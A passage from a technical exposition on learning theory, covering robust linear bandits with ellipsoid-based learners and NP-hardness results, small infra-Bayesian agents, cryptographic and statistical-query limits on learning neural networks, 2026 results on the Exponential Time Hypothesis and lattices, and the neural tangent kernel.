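The best arm is x = 1, because it pushes the outcome towards the edge of the disc, where the adversary has little room.

Kosoy and Pathak also assume a condition called transversality, which prevents the equations from describing a line or plane nearly tangent to the outcome ball. If a point satisfies the equations but lies outside the ball, its distance from the ball must be at least S times its distance from the nearest allowed average, for some fixed S between 0 and 1. The example satisfies this with S = 0.6.

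Near a tangent, small errors in u have large effects. If u is 0.8, a learner that estimates it as 0.79 misjudges the worst reward by about 0.013. If u is 1, an error of the same size changes the worst reward by 0.14. The regret bound accordingly grows as 1/S² when S is small.

### Learning the equations with an ellipsoid

Combine an arm and an average outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The true equations hold exactly when w lies in a certain linear subspace. The learner approximates the relevant part of this subspace by an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball and grows with experience. Call an average outcome plausible for an arm if the combined vector lies in the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and does the following in each block:

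1. If some arm has no plausible outcome, pick such an arm.
2. Otherwise, pick the arm whose worst plausible outcome gives the highest reward.
3. Play the arm for n rounds and average the outcomes. If the resulting vector w lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid is the set of vectors w with wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1 for a matrix V. Stretching it means adding wwᵀ to V.

In the example, suppose there are a million rounds in blocks of 10,000. No arm has a plausible outcome at first, so the learner can start anywhere, say at x = 0. The adversary responds with (0.3, −0.95), and the ellipsoid becomes a needle that ends just past (1, 0, 0.3, −0.95). Almost every other arm still has no plausible outcome. If the learner tries x = 1 next, the outcome is (0.8, −0.6), and the ellipsoid becomes a thin disc. By interpolation, every arm between 0 and 1 now has a plausible outcome,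 but almost no negative arm does, so the learner tries one, say x = −1. After that, every arm has a plausible outcome and x = 1 has the best worst case, so the learner keeps playing it. The blocks at 0 and −1 together add about 7,300 to the regret.

If the adversary later lets s rise at x = 1, the new average may lie outside the ellipsoid, and the learner will stretch the ellipsoid again. But the learner has lost nothing, because its reward was higher than expected. For the same reason, it never needs to learn about directions that the adversary doesn't use.

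The number of updates is limited because each one more than doubles the determinant of V, which multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by more than √2. Each new vector has a length of at most √3 once the balls have radius 1, so the volume can't keep growing at that rate. Kosoy and Pathak prove that there are at most about q(4 + 2 log₂ n) updates, where q is the number of coordinates in w. In the example, q = 4 and n = 10,000, so the bound is 123, which is more than the 100 blocks in the whole run. The bound becomes useful in longer runs. With 10^12 rounds in blocks of 10^8, at most 229 of the 10,000 blocks can cause an update.

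The regret bound adds up the losses from two kinds of blocks. A block that causes an update may lose up to the order of n points, but there are only about log n of these. In any other block, the average outcome is plausible, so the reward is at least the worst case the learner planned for. Averaging n noisy outcomes leaves an error of order 1/√n, so this worst case is below V by at most the order of 1/√n. Each such block therefore loses about √n points, and T/n of them lose about T/√n. The total, n + T/√n up to logarithmic factors, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and the regret is then also of order T^(2/3).

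### Ending blocks early

This algorithm always finishes a block, even if the first few outcomes already show that the ellipsoid is badly wrong. A second algorithm replaces the sharp boundary between plausible and implausible outcomes with a penalty. Let p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w, which is 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid and larger outside it. The learner plays the arm with the highest score

U(x) = min over outcomes y in D of [ r(x, y) + λ × p(x, y) ],

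where λ is √T, rounded up. It recomputes the average outcome after every round and ends the block once the number of rounds in the block times p reaches 1. In the update, it multiplies wwᵀ by the number of rounds, so that longer blocks count for more.

The first block lasts one round. If the learner keeps playing the same arm in the example and the average stays on the edge of the disc, the later blocks last 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, so a million rounds contain about 20 blocks. In general, the number of blocks grows as log T. Each block loses at most about 4λ points, plus an error of order 1/λ per round. Over the whole run, the loss comes to λ log T + T/λ, which is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The rate can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors, because robust linear bandits include ordinary stochastic linear bandits,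 which already had a proven lower bound of order √T.

Kosoy and Pathak write that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, then improved the bound to √T. Kosoy and Pathak also used AI models to draft the proofs in the appendix.

### Turning a worst case into a maximum

Both algorithms choose an arm by maximizing a score that is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum.

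The idea is easiest to see when the learner knows the true equation. At x = 1, the adversary minimizes s subject to u = 0.8. Drop this constraint and instead add a charge of z × (u − 0.8) to the reward. The minimum over the whole disc is then

−√(1 + z²) − 0.8z.

This can't exceed the true worst case, whatever z is, because the charge vanishes when u = 0.8. With z = 0 it gives −1, with z = −1 it gives −0.614, and with z = −4/3 it gives exactly −0.6. So the worst case equals the maximum over z, and the learner can find the best arm by maximizing

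−√(1 + z²) − z(0.3 + 0.5x)

over x and z together.

The penalty score works in the same way, with one multiplier for each coordinate of w. Once both balls are centred at zero and have radius 1, the score becomes

U(x) = a·x + max over z of [ z₀ + z_X·x − ‖b + z_D‖ − zᵀVz/(4λ) ],

where z₀, z_X and z_D are the parts of z that correspond to the 1, the arm and the outcome, and z ranges over a ball of radius 4λ.

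The product z_X·x still keeps this from being an ordinary convex problem, but it can be written as a quadratic program with only six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed and one of them describes a bounded ellipsoid. His algorithm returns an approximate solution, and its running time depends on the logarithm of the error, so extra precision adds little time. Kosoy and Pathak choose an error of 1/T, which adds at most 1 to the total regret.

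A ball requires one quadratic constraint in any dimension, but an n-dimensional cube requires 2n linear constraints, so Bienstock's theorem doesn't apply to the cube.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak show that no algorithm can get around this obstacle unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, possibly a randomized one. In the table, a polytope is a flat-sided shape, and a simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart.

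| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | As above | Efficient learner |
| Simplex | Ball | As above | Efficient learner |
| Polytope | Ball | As above | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | As above | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | The outcome's coefficients depend on the arm | NP-hard |

A simplex of arms is easy to handle because it has few corners, and no other arm does better than some random choice among them. The standard bandit algorithm Exp3 can therefore treat the corners as a short list of arms. For an n-dimensional cube, that list would have 2^n entries, even though the cube has only 2n faces.

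The hardness proof for cubes uses the same geometry as the small example. It starts from MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible cross from one side to the other. For a network with n points and m links, an arm assigns each point i a number x_i between −1 and 1. An outcome consists of one number for each link and the reward s, and together these numbers must lie in a ball of radius 1. The learner is given the true hypothesis that the number for the link between points i and j averages (x_i − x_j)/(4m).

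The adversary again makes s as low as the ball allows. To leave the adversary as little room as possible, the learner must maximize the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all links. With the other numbers fixed, this sum is a convex function of x_i, so the learner can always move x_i to one of −1 or 1 without lowering the sum. The best arm is therefore at a corner of the cube, where every point is on side −1 or side 1. A link between the sides contributes 4 and any other link contributes 0, so finding the best arm means finding the largest cut. If the arms filled a ball instead, the sum would be easy to maximize, because the answer would be an eigenvector of a matrix.

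Here the worst-case reasoning creates the difficulty. If each arm had a single average outcome that depended linearly on the arm, the expected reward would be linear too, and linear programming would quickly find the best arm in the cube. When the outcome's coefficients depend on the arm, the problem can be hard even without worst-case reasoning over credal sets. In Kosoy and Pathak's hard instances of such problems, each arm has only one possible average outcome, and that outcome is the same under every hypothesis. The learner has nothing to learn, but finding the best arm still means maximizing a cubic function that encodes an NP-hard problem.

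These proofs show that planning is hard. Learning is then hard too, because a planner could find a good arm by running a fast learner in a simulation. In Kosoy and Pathak's version, the simulated adversary always gives nearly the worst outcome, and the planner takes the arm the learner chose in a random round. If the learner's regret is at most P × T^(1−α), about (6P/ε)^(1/α) rounds suffice to find an arm within ε of the best with probability at least 2/3. In the MAX-CUT game, the best values for cuts of k and k − 1 links differ by at least 1/(8m²), so distinguishing them requires only inverse-polynomial accuracy and a polynomial number of simulated rounds.

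The hard cases include many natural problems, such as any problem whose outcomes come from a finite list, because the distributions over that list form a simplex. Kosoy's traffic example also falls outside the efficient case, because the light timings and trip counts both form boxes and the waiting time isn't linear in the timings. The efficient case allows hypotheses that describe the world only in part, but it lacks states and a preference for simple hypotheses, and a frugal universal prior needs both.

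### Easy planning with hard learning

Kosoy and Pathak give an example of a problem that is easy to plan for but hard to learn. Each hypothesis and each arm is a group of k people chosen from n. An outcome assigns every pair of people a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average over the pairs inside the group the learner picks. Under the hypothesis for group U, every pair inside U gets a 1, and the adversary chooses the numbers for the other pairs. A learner that knows U can pick U and earn 1 per round.

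Now suppose the adversary shows the same outcome in every round, and this outcome describes a network of acquaintances, with a 1 for each pair who know each other and a 0 for each pair who don't. If some group of k people all know each other, the outcome fits the hypothesis for that group, so a good learner must earn close to 1 per round. But any group that contains two strangers earns at most 1 − 2/(k(k − 1)), so the learner must find k people who all know each other. This is the NP-hard problem CLIQUE. With 100 people and groups of ten, an exhaustive search would have to check about 1.7 × 10^13 groups.

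Unlike in the password game, the learner has enough information early on. It sees the whole network after one round, and with unlimited computation it could make the right choice from then on. The hard part is finding a hypothesis that fits the data. The network problem is outside the linear setting because its reward multiplies coordinates of the arm by coordinates of the outcome. Kosoy and Pathak ask which other oracles, combined with a planning oracle, would be enough to guarantee an efficient learner.

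### Small infra-Bayesian agents in practice

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built infra-Bayesian agents for problems small enough to handle directly. Each agent stores a finite list of evaluators, each made up of a probability distribution, a weight and a constant. An evaluator's value for a policy is the weight times the policy's expected reward under the distribution, plus the constant. The agent scores each policy in a grid of candidates by its lowest value across the list, then follows the policy with the highest score.

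When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds to the constant the reward it would have expected from those histories. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. The list never grows, because only the corners of a set of evaluators can determine the lowest value, and the update creates no new corners.

With a single evaluator, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one. Aryal and colleagues then tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with a large prize only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

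In a third test, one arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Bayesian agents with certain priors would choose the first arm, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

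The most informative test had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was the 0.7 arm, but it assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward.

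| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.60 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.60 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.60 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.60 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.40 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent outperformed only the Bayesians with a badly wrong prior and matched the one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the well-informed Bayesian. It kept playing the worse arm, which behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so it could never learn that the other arm was safe.

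This loss arises partly because Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the actual world. In a robust bandit, "safe or risky" could be a single hypothesis with a worst-case value of 0.3 per round, and always playing the worse arm would then cause no regret. If "safe" were also a separate hypothesis, a learner with low regret would have to find out whether it was true, which it could do only by risking the dangerous arm.

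Aryal and colleagues note that their agents' regret still grows linearly with time. The agents handle only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, so the tests give no evidence about whether infra-Bayesian learning can stay fast with a large hypothesis class.

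## Why neural networks are hard to learn in the worst case

Unless some widely trusted cryptographic assumptions are false, no efficient algorithm can learn every small neural network. Theorems of this kind are a problem for Kosoy's suggestion that deep learning may already learn a frugal universal prior. They usually concern probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner sees random inputs x with labels f(x), where f is an unknown function from a known class. With high probability, it must output a hypothesis that correctly labels nearly all new inputs from the same distribution. The learner takes no actions, so this setting doesn't involve exploration or traps.

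### Finding the formula and predicting its output

Some theorems assume that the learner's hypothesis must have the same form as f. Suppose f is an OR of three terms, each of which is an AND of variables or their negations. Finding three terms that fit a set of examples is NP-hard, because the examples can encode the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ. Each point i becomes an example with label 1 in which only variable i is false. Each link between i and j becomes an example with label 0 in which only variables i and j are false. Given a valid colouring, the term for red requires the variables of all the non-red points to be true. The terms for the other two colours work the same way, and together the three terms fit every example. Any three terms that fit the examples also yield a valid colouring, if each term is assigned its own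 colour and each point takes the colour of a term that its example satisfies.

Predicting f is nevertheless easy. Multiplying out the formula turns it into an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of three parts, one from each term. With 100 variables, there are 200³, or 8 million, possible clauses. The learner starts with all of them and deletes any clause that is false on an example with label 1. The AND of the remaining clauses predicts well, although it may not be equivalent to any three-term formula.

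Deep learning has the same freedom, since a trained network can be much larger than the function that generated the data. Proofs that it is NP-hard to find the best network of a given size therefore don't rule out efficient prediction. Proving that no efficient method can predict well requires stronger assumptions, and all the known ones come from cryptography or state that typical instances of some problem are hard.

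### Ciphers inside small networks

A pseudorandom function family is a large collection of functions, each selected by a secret key. Each function is fast to compute, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are set by independent coin tosses. Valiant pointed out in 1984 that no efficient algorithm can learn such a family, because a learner that predicted outputs on new inputs better than chance could be used to distinguish the function from a random one.

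Learning can be computationally hard even when the data identify the right function. If a secret 128-bit key determines the labels, each random example eliminates about half of the wrong keys, so 150 examples almost certainly leave only the right one, but finding it among 3 × 10^38 candidates is hard. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom function families, and polynomial-size networks can compute these functions because their units can act as logic gates. In that case, no efficient learner can predict the outputs of every polynomial-size network, even on uniformly random inputs and even if it can query the label of any input it chooses.

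Those networks may need many layers. To find simpler functions that are hard to learn, Kearns and Valiant used public-key ciphers in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a cipher, but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make training examples for the decryption function by encrypting her own messages and labeling each ciphertext with its message. A learner that could predict the function from these examples would break the cipher.

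A toy version of the RSA cipher shows how Kearns and Valiant simplified the decryption function. The public number is 55, the product of the secret primes 5 and 11. To encrypt 2, the sender cubes it to get 8. To decrypt 8, the receiver raises it to the secret power 27 and takes the remainder after dividing by 55. This normally takes a long chain of squarings, but anyone can do the squaring without knowing the secret power, so Kearns and Valiant put the results in the input. The input becomes 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36, which are the remainders of the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers of 8. The only secret left in the function is which of these entries to multiply. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, it only has to multiply 8, 9, 16 and 36, which leaves a remainder of 2.

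A circuit of logarithmic depth can carry out this multiplication. Kearns and Valiant concluded that if breaking RSA or factoring integers is hard, no efficient learner can predict all Boolean formulas of polynomial size. The same applies to networks with a constant number of layers whose units output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

The hardness result also applies to finite automata with polynomially many states. An automaton reads its input only once, from left to right, but the input can contain many copies of the same string, so the automaton can read an earlier part again in the next copy. Anyone can make these copies, so they don't help the eavesdropper.

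Servedio describes how Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov extended the hardness results to even shallower networks by using Oded Regev's ciphers, which are based on lattices. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Finding its shortest nonzero vector appears to be intractable in hundreds of dimensions. To decrypt a bit, one computes a sum t of the ciphertext's numbers, using secret weights, and checks whether t is close to a whole number. This amounts to checking that t lies outside each of a polynomial number of intervals, and t lies outside the interval from a to b if (t − a)(t − b) is positive.

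Each of these conditions is quadratic in the inputs, but it becomes linear if the products of all pairs of inputs are added as extra inputs (5,050 products for 100 inputs). A single unit can check a linear condition, which defines a halfspace, the set of points on one side of a plane. A network with one hidden layer can therefore decrypt by having each hidden unit check one condition and the output unit check that they all hold. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) proves stronger lower bounds for this class, but nobody knows whether even intersections of two halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time.

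### Random inputs and exact labels

The inputs in these proofs are ciphertexts with extra numbers attached. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) showed that learning is generally hard on simpler inputs too, if local pseudorandom generators exist. A local pseudorandom generator has a secret seed of n bits and computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to k seed bits, whose randomly chosen positions are public. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every s > 1, there are a constant k and a rule for which no efficient algorithm can distinguish n^s output bits from coin tosses with an advantage of more than 1/3.

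One candidate rule adds the parity of some of the k bits to the majority vote of the others, modulo 2. For s = 2, the conjecture is that ten bits in the parity and 73 in the vote are enough. A 1,000-bit seed would then produce a million output bits, each depending on only 83 bits of the seed.

Every output bit can serve as a training example, with the k positions as the input and the bit as the label. The unknown function only looks up a few seed bits and applies the rule, but a learner that could predict it would distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. Daniely and Vardi used this to prove that ReLU networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. (A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.)

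They also settled a question from 1989 by proving that automata are hard to predict even slightly better than chance on uniformly random strings. Ronca and De Giacomo's agent learns an automaton from random actions, but its time bound grows when two states are hard to tell apart, so it doesn't guarantee efficient learning in these hard cases. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm learns every automaton efficiently, but it relies on choosing its own strings and receiving a counterexample whenever its hypothesis is wrong.

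Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of hidden layers needed for hardness to two, still with Gaussian inputs and exact labels, in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. They assume that Learning with Rounding is hard. In that problem, the secret is a list of whole numbers w, and the label of an input x is the weighted sum w·x, reduced modulo q and rounded to one of p levels. Take q = 16, p = 4 and w = (3, 7, 2). For x = (5, 2, 4), the sum is 37, which is 5 modulo 16. Multiplying by 4/16 gives 1.25, which rounds to a label of 1. Without the rounding, a learner could find w by solving linear equations.

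To move from random bits to Gaussian inputs, Chen and colleagues refined a conversion that Daniely and Vardi had devised:

1. Take an example whose input consists of random bits.
2. For each bit, draw the size of a Gaussian number at random, and make the number positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The resulting input is exactly Gaussian.
3. Lower the label towards 0 if any of the numbers is very close to 0.

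The third step is necessary because a ReLU network is continuous and can't jump from one label to another when a number changes sign. A learner can carry out all three steps without knowing the function. Daniely and Vardi's version adds two hidden layers to the original function. Chen and colleagues' refined version adds only one, but to do this they have to assume that Learning with Rounding is hard even for quasi-polynomial-time algorithms.

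Earlier work left open whether a network with one hidden layer is hard to learn from Gaussian inputs and exact labels. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that learning such a network is hard when the labels are slightly noisy, provided that finding short lattice vectors is hard. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) had studied a smaller noisy case, a single unit that outputs the cosine of a weighted sum of its inputs.

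Letting a learner choose its inputs helps only with very shallow networks. If it can ask for the label of any input, it can efficiently learn networks with one hidden layer. But Chen and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that even this learner can't efficiently learn networks with more than some constant number of layers.

### Parities and averages

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, has a further weakness that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The standard example is the parity function. For a set S of positions in a string of n bits, let

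χ_S(x) = +1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1, and −1 otherwise.

There are 2^n parity functions, one for each set S of input bits. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated on random inputs. A small network with one hidden layer can represent any of them by adding up the bits in S and passing the total through a zigzag function that alternates between +1 and −1.

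A statistical query algorithm submits a function φ(x, y) of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ over the data to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Michael Kearns introduced this model to design learners that tolerate randomly flipped labels, and he proved that statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn parities.

Because y is always +1 or −1, every query can be written as a(x) + y × b(x). Only the average of the second term depends on S, and it equals the correlation between b and χ_S. The parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of b's correlations with all 2^n of them add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² sets S can have a correlation above τ in absolute value. For every other S, the average of a is within τ of the correct answer, and the learner learns almost nothing about S from it.

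For n = 30, there are about 1.07 billion parities. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query can eliminate at most 10,000 of them, so 1,000 queries eliminate less than 1%. For n = 100, eliminating them all would take about 10^26 queries.

Gaussian elimination solves the same problem easily because it uses individual examples. Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions are in S. Suppose n is 3, and the strings 110 and 011 have odd parity on S while 111 has even parity. Together, 110 and 111 imply that position 3 is in S. Then 011 implies that position 2 is not in S, and 110 implies that position 1 is. For n = 30, forty random examples identify S with about 99.9% probability.

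This method fails when some labels are flipped. If 10% of labels are wrong and n is 1,000, the probability that n examples are all labeled correctly is about 10^(−46). According to Servedio, the best known algorithm for learning noisy parities takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Gradient descent resembles a statistical query algorithm because it moves the weights according to an average over the data. If the network with weights w outputs p_w(x), the gradient of half the squared error is the average of

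(p_w(x) − χ_S(x)) × ∇p_w(x).

The gradient depends on S only through the correlation between the parity and ∇p_w. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) showed that this makes the variance of the gradient over a random choice of S exponentially small in n. For this loss, the variance is at most the average squared length of ∇p_w divided by 2^n. If that average is 1 and n is 30, changing S typically moves the gradient by about 0.00003. Detecting such a small change takes around a billion examples, about as many as there are different inputs. In the 2017 paper's experiments, as recounted in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), a network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits.

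*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a similar bound for averages over a finite sample and shows that training on intermediate steps removes the difficulty. Gradient descent can also learn a parity when S contains only a few positions.

Statistical query bounds for parities were hard to extend to networks with real-valued outputs. If any two different functions in a finite class almost never give the same output, one example is enough to identify the target function f. A learner can then use one query to get the first digit of f's number in a list of the whole class, another to get the second digit, and so on. Researchers therefore thought that such bounds required noisy labels. The networks of Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because they all output 0 on a sizeable share of inputs. Learning them takes more than polynomially many queries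 or extremely accurate answers, whether or not any cryptographic assumption holds.

### Gradient descent on single examples

Training usually computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, and in the extreme case from just one. A gradient from one example can contain much more information than an average over all inputs. For example, if a linear unit w·x starts with zero weights and has one input fixed at 1, one step on an example (x, y) makes the weights a multiple of y × x. The weights then store the whole example, including its label. When y is a parity of two or more bits, y × x averages to zero over all inputs, so the averaged gradient doesn't preserve the example.

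*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a general version of this observation. If some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class from examples, then so can a polynomial-size network trained by gradient descent on one example at a time, from a suitable starting point. Roughly, some of the initial weights encode a circuit for the learning algorithm and others serve as memory. The gradient steps write examples into the memory and run the algorithm. When the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns parities. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Abbe and Sandon had only said they believed that a careful starting point would make this possible.

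The starting point is contrived, since someone has to program the learning algorithm into it. The theorem therefore doesn't suggest that ordinary training from random weights learns parities, but it does mean that the statistical query bounds don't limit every use of gradient descent. The cryptographic bounds cover every efficient learner, including Abbe and Sandon's networks.

### The assumptions after 2026

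Assumptions of this kind sometimes turn out to be false. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived several hardness results from a new conjecture about random constraint problems, but other researchers soon refuted the conjecture. Later work derived many of the same results from weaker assumptions.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was shown to be false in October 2026. An OpenAI model refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a computer-checked proof. Golowich and colleagues' lower bounds on planning with informative sensors assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer rule anything out, although a weaker hypothesis might replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new methods have no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer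 than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

None of the learning results above assumes the hypothesis, but its refutation has led to new attacks on some lattice problems by non-quantum computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, derives an attack that takes about 2^(M/√(log M)) steps on an encoding of size M. If M is 65,536, this is roughly 2^16384 steps, ignoring constants. The learning results need at most hardness against quasi-polynomial time, such as M^(log M), which is only 2^256 for the same M.

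Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 runs in quasi-polynomial time for certain structured lattices. A structured lattice has a symmetry that lets a short list of numbers describe many vectors. For example, a lattice might contain (−d, a, b, c) whenever it contains (a, b, c, d). This symmetry makes ciphers more efficient but gives attackers something to exploit. According to a panel of cryptographers in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack takes n^(O(log n)) steps when each structured component has dimension n and the number of components is fixed.

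The attack improves on older ones only when n is extremely large, but the standard ciphers use an n of 256, 512 or 1,024, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream ciphers of either kind. Its other three papers support the security of lattice ciphers, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

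| Result | Hard to learn | Problem assumed hard | Lattices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Automata, formulas, networks of majority units | Factoring, breaking RSA | None |
| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersections of halfspaces | Finding short vectors | Unstructured |
| Daniely and Vardi | Three hidden layers; automata on random strings | Breaking local generators | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Learning with Rounding | Unstructured |
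| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | One hidden layer with noise | Finding short vectors | Unstructured |

None of these results depends on structured lattices, so Anthropic's algorithm doesn't affect them. The evidence that Learning with Rounding is hard is somewhat weaker than for the other lattice problems. A proof connects it to the better-studied Learning with Errors, which adds small random errors instead of rounding, but only when the number of examples is limited. Chen and colleagues assume it is hard for any polynomial number of examples.

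A fast quantum attack on one of these problems wouldn't provide a fast classical learner. Kearns and Valiant's proof turns a learner into an attack that runs on the same kind of computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, but nobody knows a fast classical method, so Kearns and Valiant's theorem still limits learners on classical computers.

Some lattice results depend more on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers. In one theorem, Klivans and Sherstov turn an efficient classical learner into a quantum algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. If a fast quantum algorithm for this problem on unstructured lattices existed, the theorem would no longer be evidence that classical learning is hard. Learning with Errors might still be hard for classical computers, but researchers would have less reason to think so.

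### Natural data

These theorems rule out an efficient learner that succeeds on every network in a class. The networks on which efficient learners fail have secret keys in their weights, and nothing suggests that the function from photographs to the names of objects contains such a key. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such a lower bound is only as strong as the cryptographic assumption and the distribution that the cipher generates. Some real data, such as encrypted internet traffic, do come from ciphers, but no efficient learner could do better on this traffic than one that treats it as noise.

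A preference for small networks or short programs doesn't exclude the hard cases, because a 128-bit key adds only 128 bits to the description. Learning can be much faster on more favourable inputs. The best known algorithm for learning an OR of polynomially many AND terms in n variables takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n on arbitrary inputs, but there is a quasi-polynomial algorithm for uniformly random inputs. On random inputs, the learner can ignore long terms, because a term with 30 variables is true on only about one input in a billion. Network size also matters. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm for learning ReLU networks without bias terms on Gaussian inputs. For a fixed network size and permitted error, its running time is polynomial in the dimension, although it may grow very quickly with the size. Their own hard networks grow with the dimension, so that polynomial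 bound doesn't cover them.

But the Gaussian results show that simple inputs don't guarantee easy learning, and well-behaved target functions don't guarantee it either. In an earlier paper, Daniely and Vardi proved, under an assumption about random logical formulas, that learning can be hard when the inputs are arbitrary, even if the network's weights come from a natural random distribution. Abbe and Sandon describe similar evidence from Ohad Shamir that neither kind of assumption is enough by itself for gradient-based methods. A theory of why deep learning works will probably have to restrict both the inputs and the target function.

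## Functions that gradient descent provably learns

Theorists have nevertheless proved that gradient descent learns some classes of functions efficiently. They restrict both the inputs and the target function, usually by assuming that the inputs are random with independent coordinates and that the function depends on only a few directions in the input space.

### Very wide networks as fixed kernels

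If training changes a network's weights only slightly, from w₀ to w, the output is approximately linear in the change:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (w − w₀) · ∇f(x; w₀).

In a very wide network, each weight only needs to move slightly, because many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) at the initial weights w₀ then acts as a fixed list of features of x, and training only sets how much each feature counts. This is equivalent to kernel regression, which makes predictions using a measure of similarity between inputs. Here that measure is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel depends only on the architecture. The theorems about this regime cover ordinary gradient descent on all layers at once, provided the network is wide enough and its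 weights start at the usual scale.

This regime guarantees that a network can learn low-degree polynomials. But kernel methods need about d^q examples to learn polynomials of degree q in d inputs, or about a billion examples for degree 3 and 1,000 inputs (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024, *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*). The kernel treats all inputs alike, so it gives equal weight to each of the 166,167,000 products of three different inputs. Learning one such product therefore takes about as much data as learning an arbitrary combination of them all. The number of examples needed is polynomial in d for any fixed degree, but linear regression on a list of products would do about as well.

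### A sawtooth the kernel cannot fit

*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) examines which targets expose this weakness when the input is a single angle on a circle. In this setting, the NTK gives a wave with k oscillations a weight of about 1/k², so it strongly favours smooth functions. Adding layers to the network doesn't change this rate.

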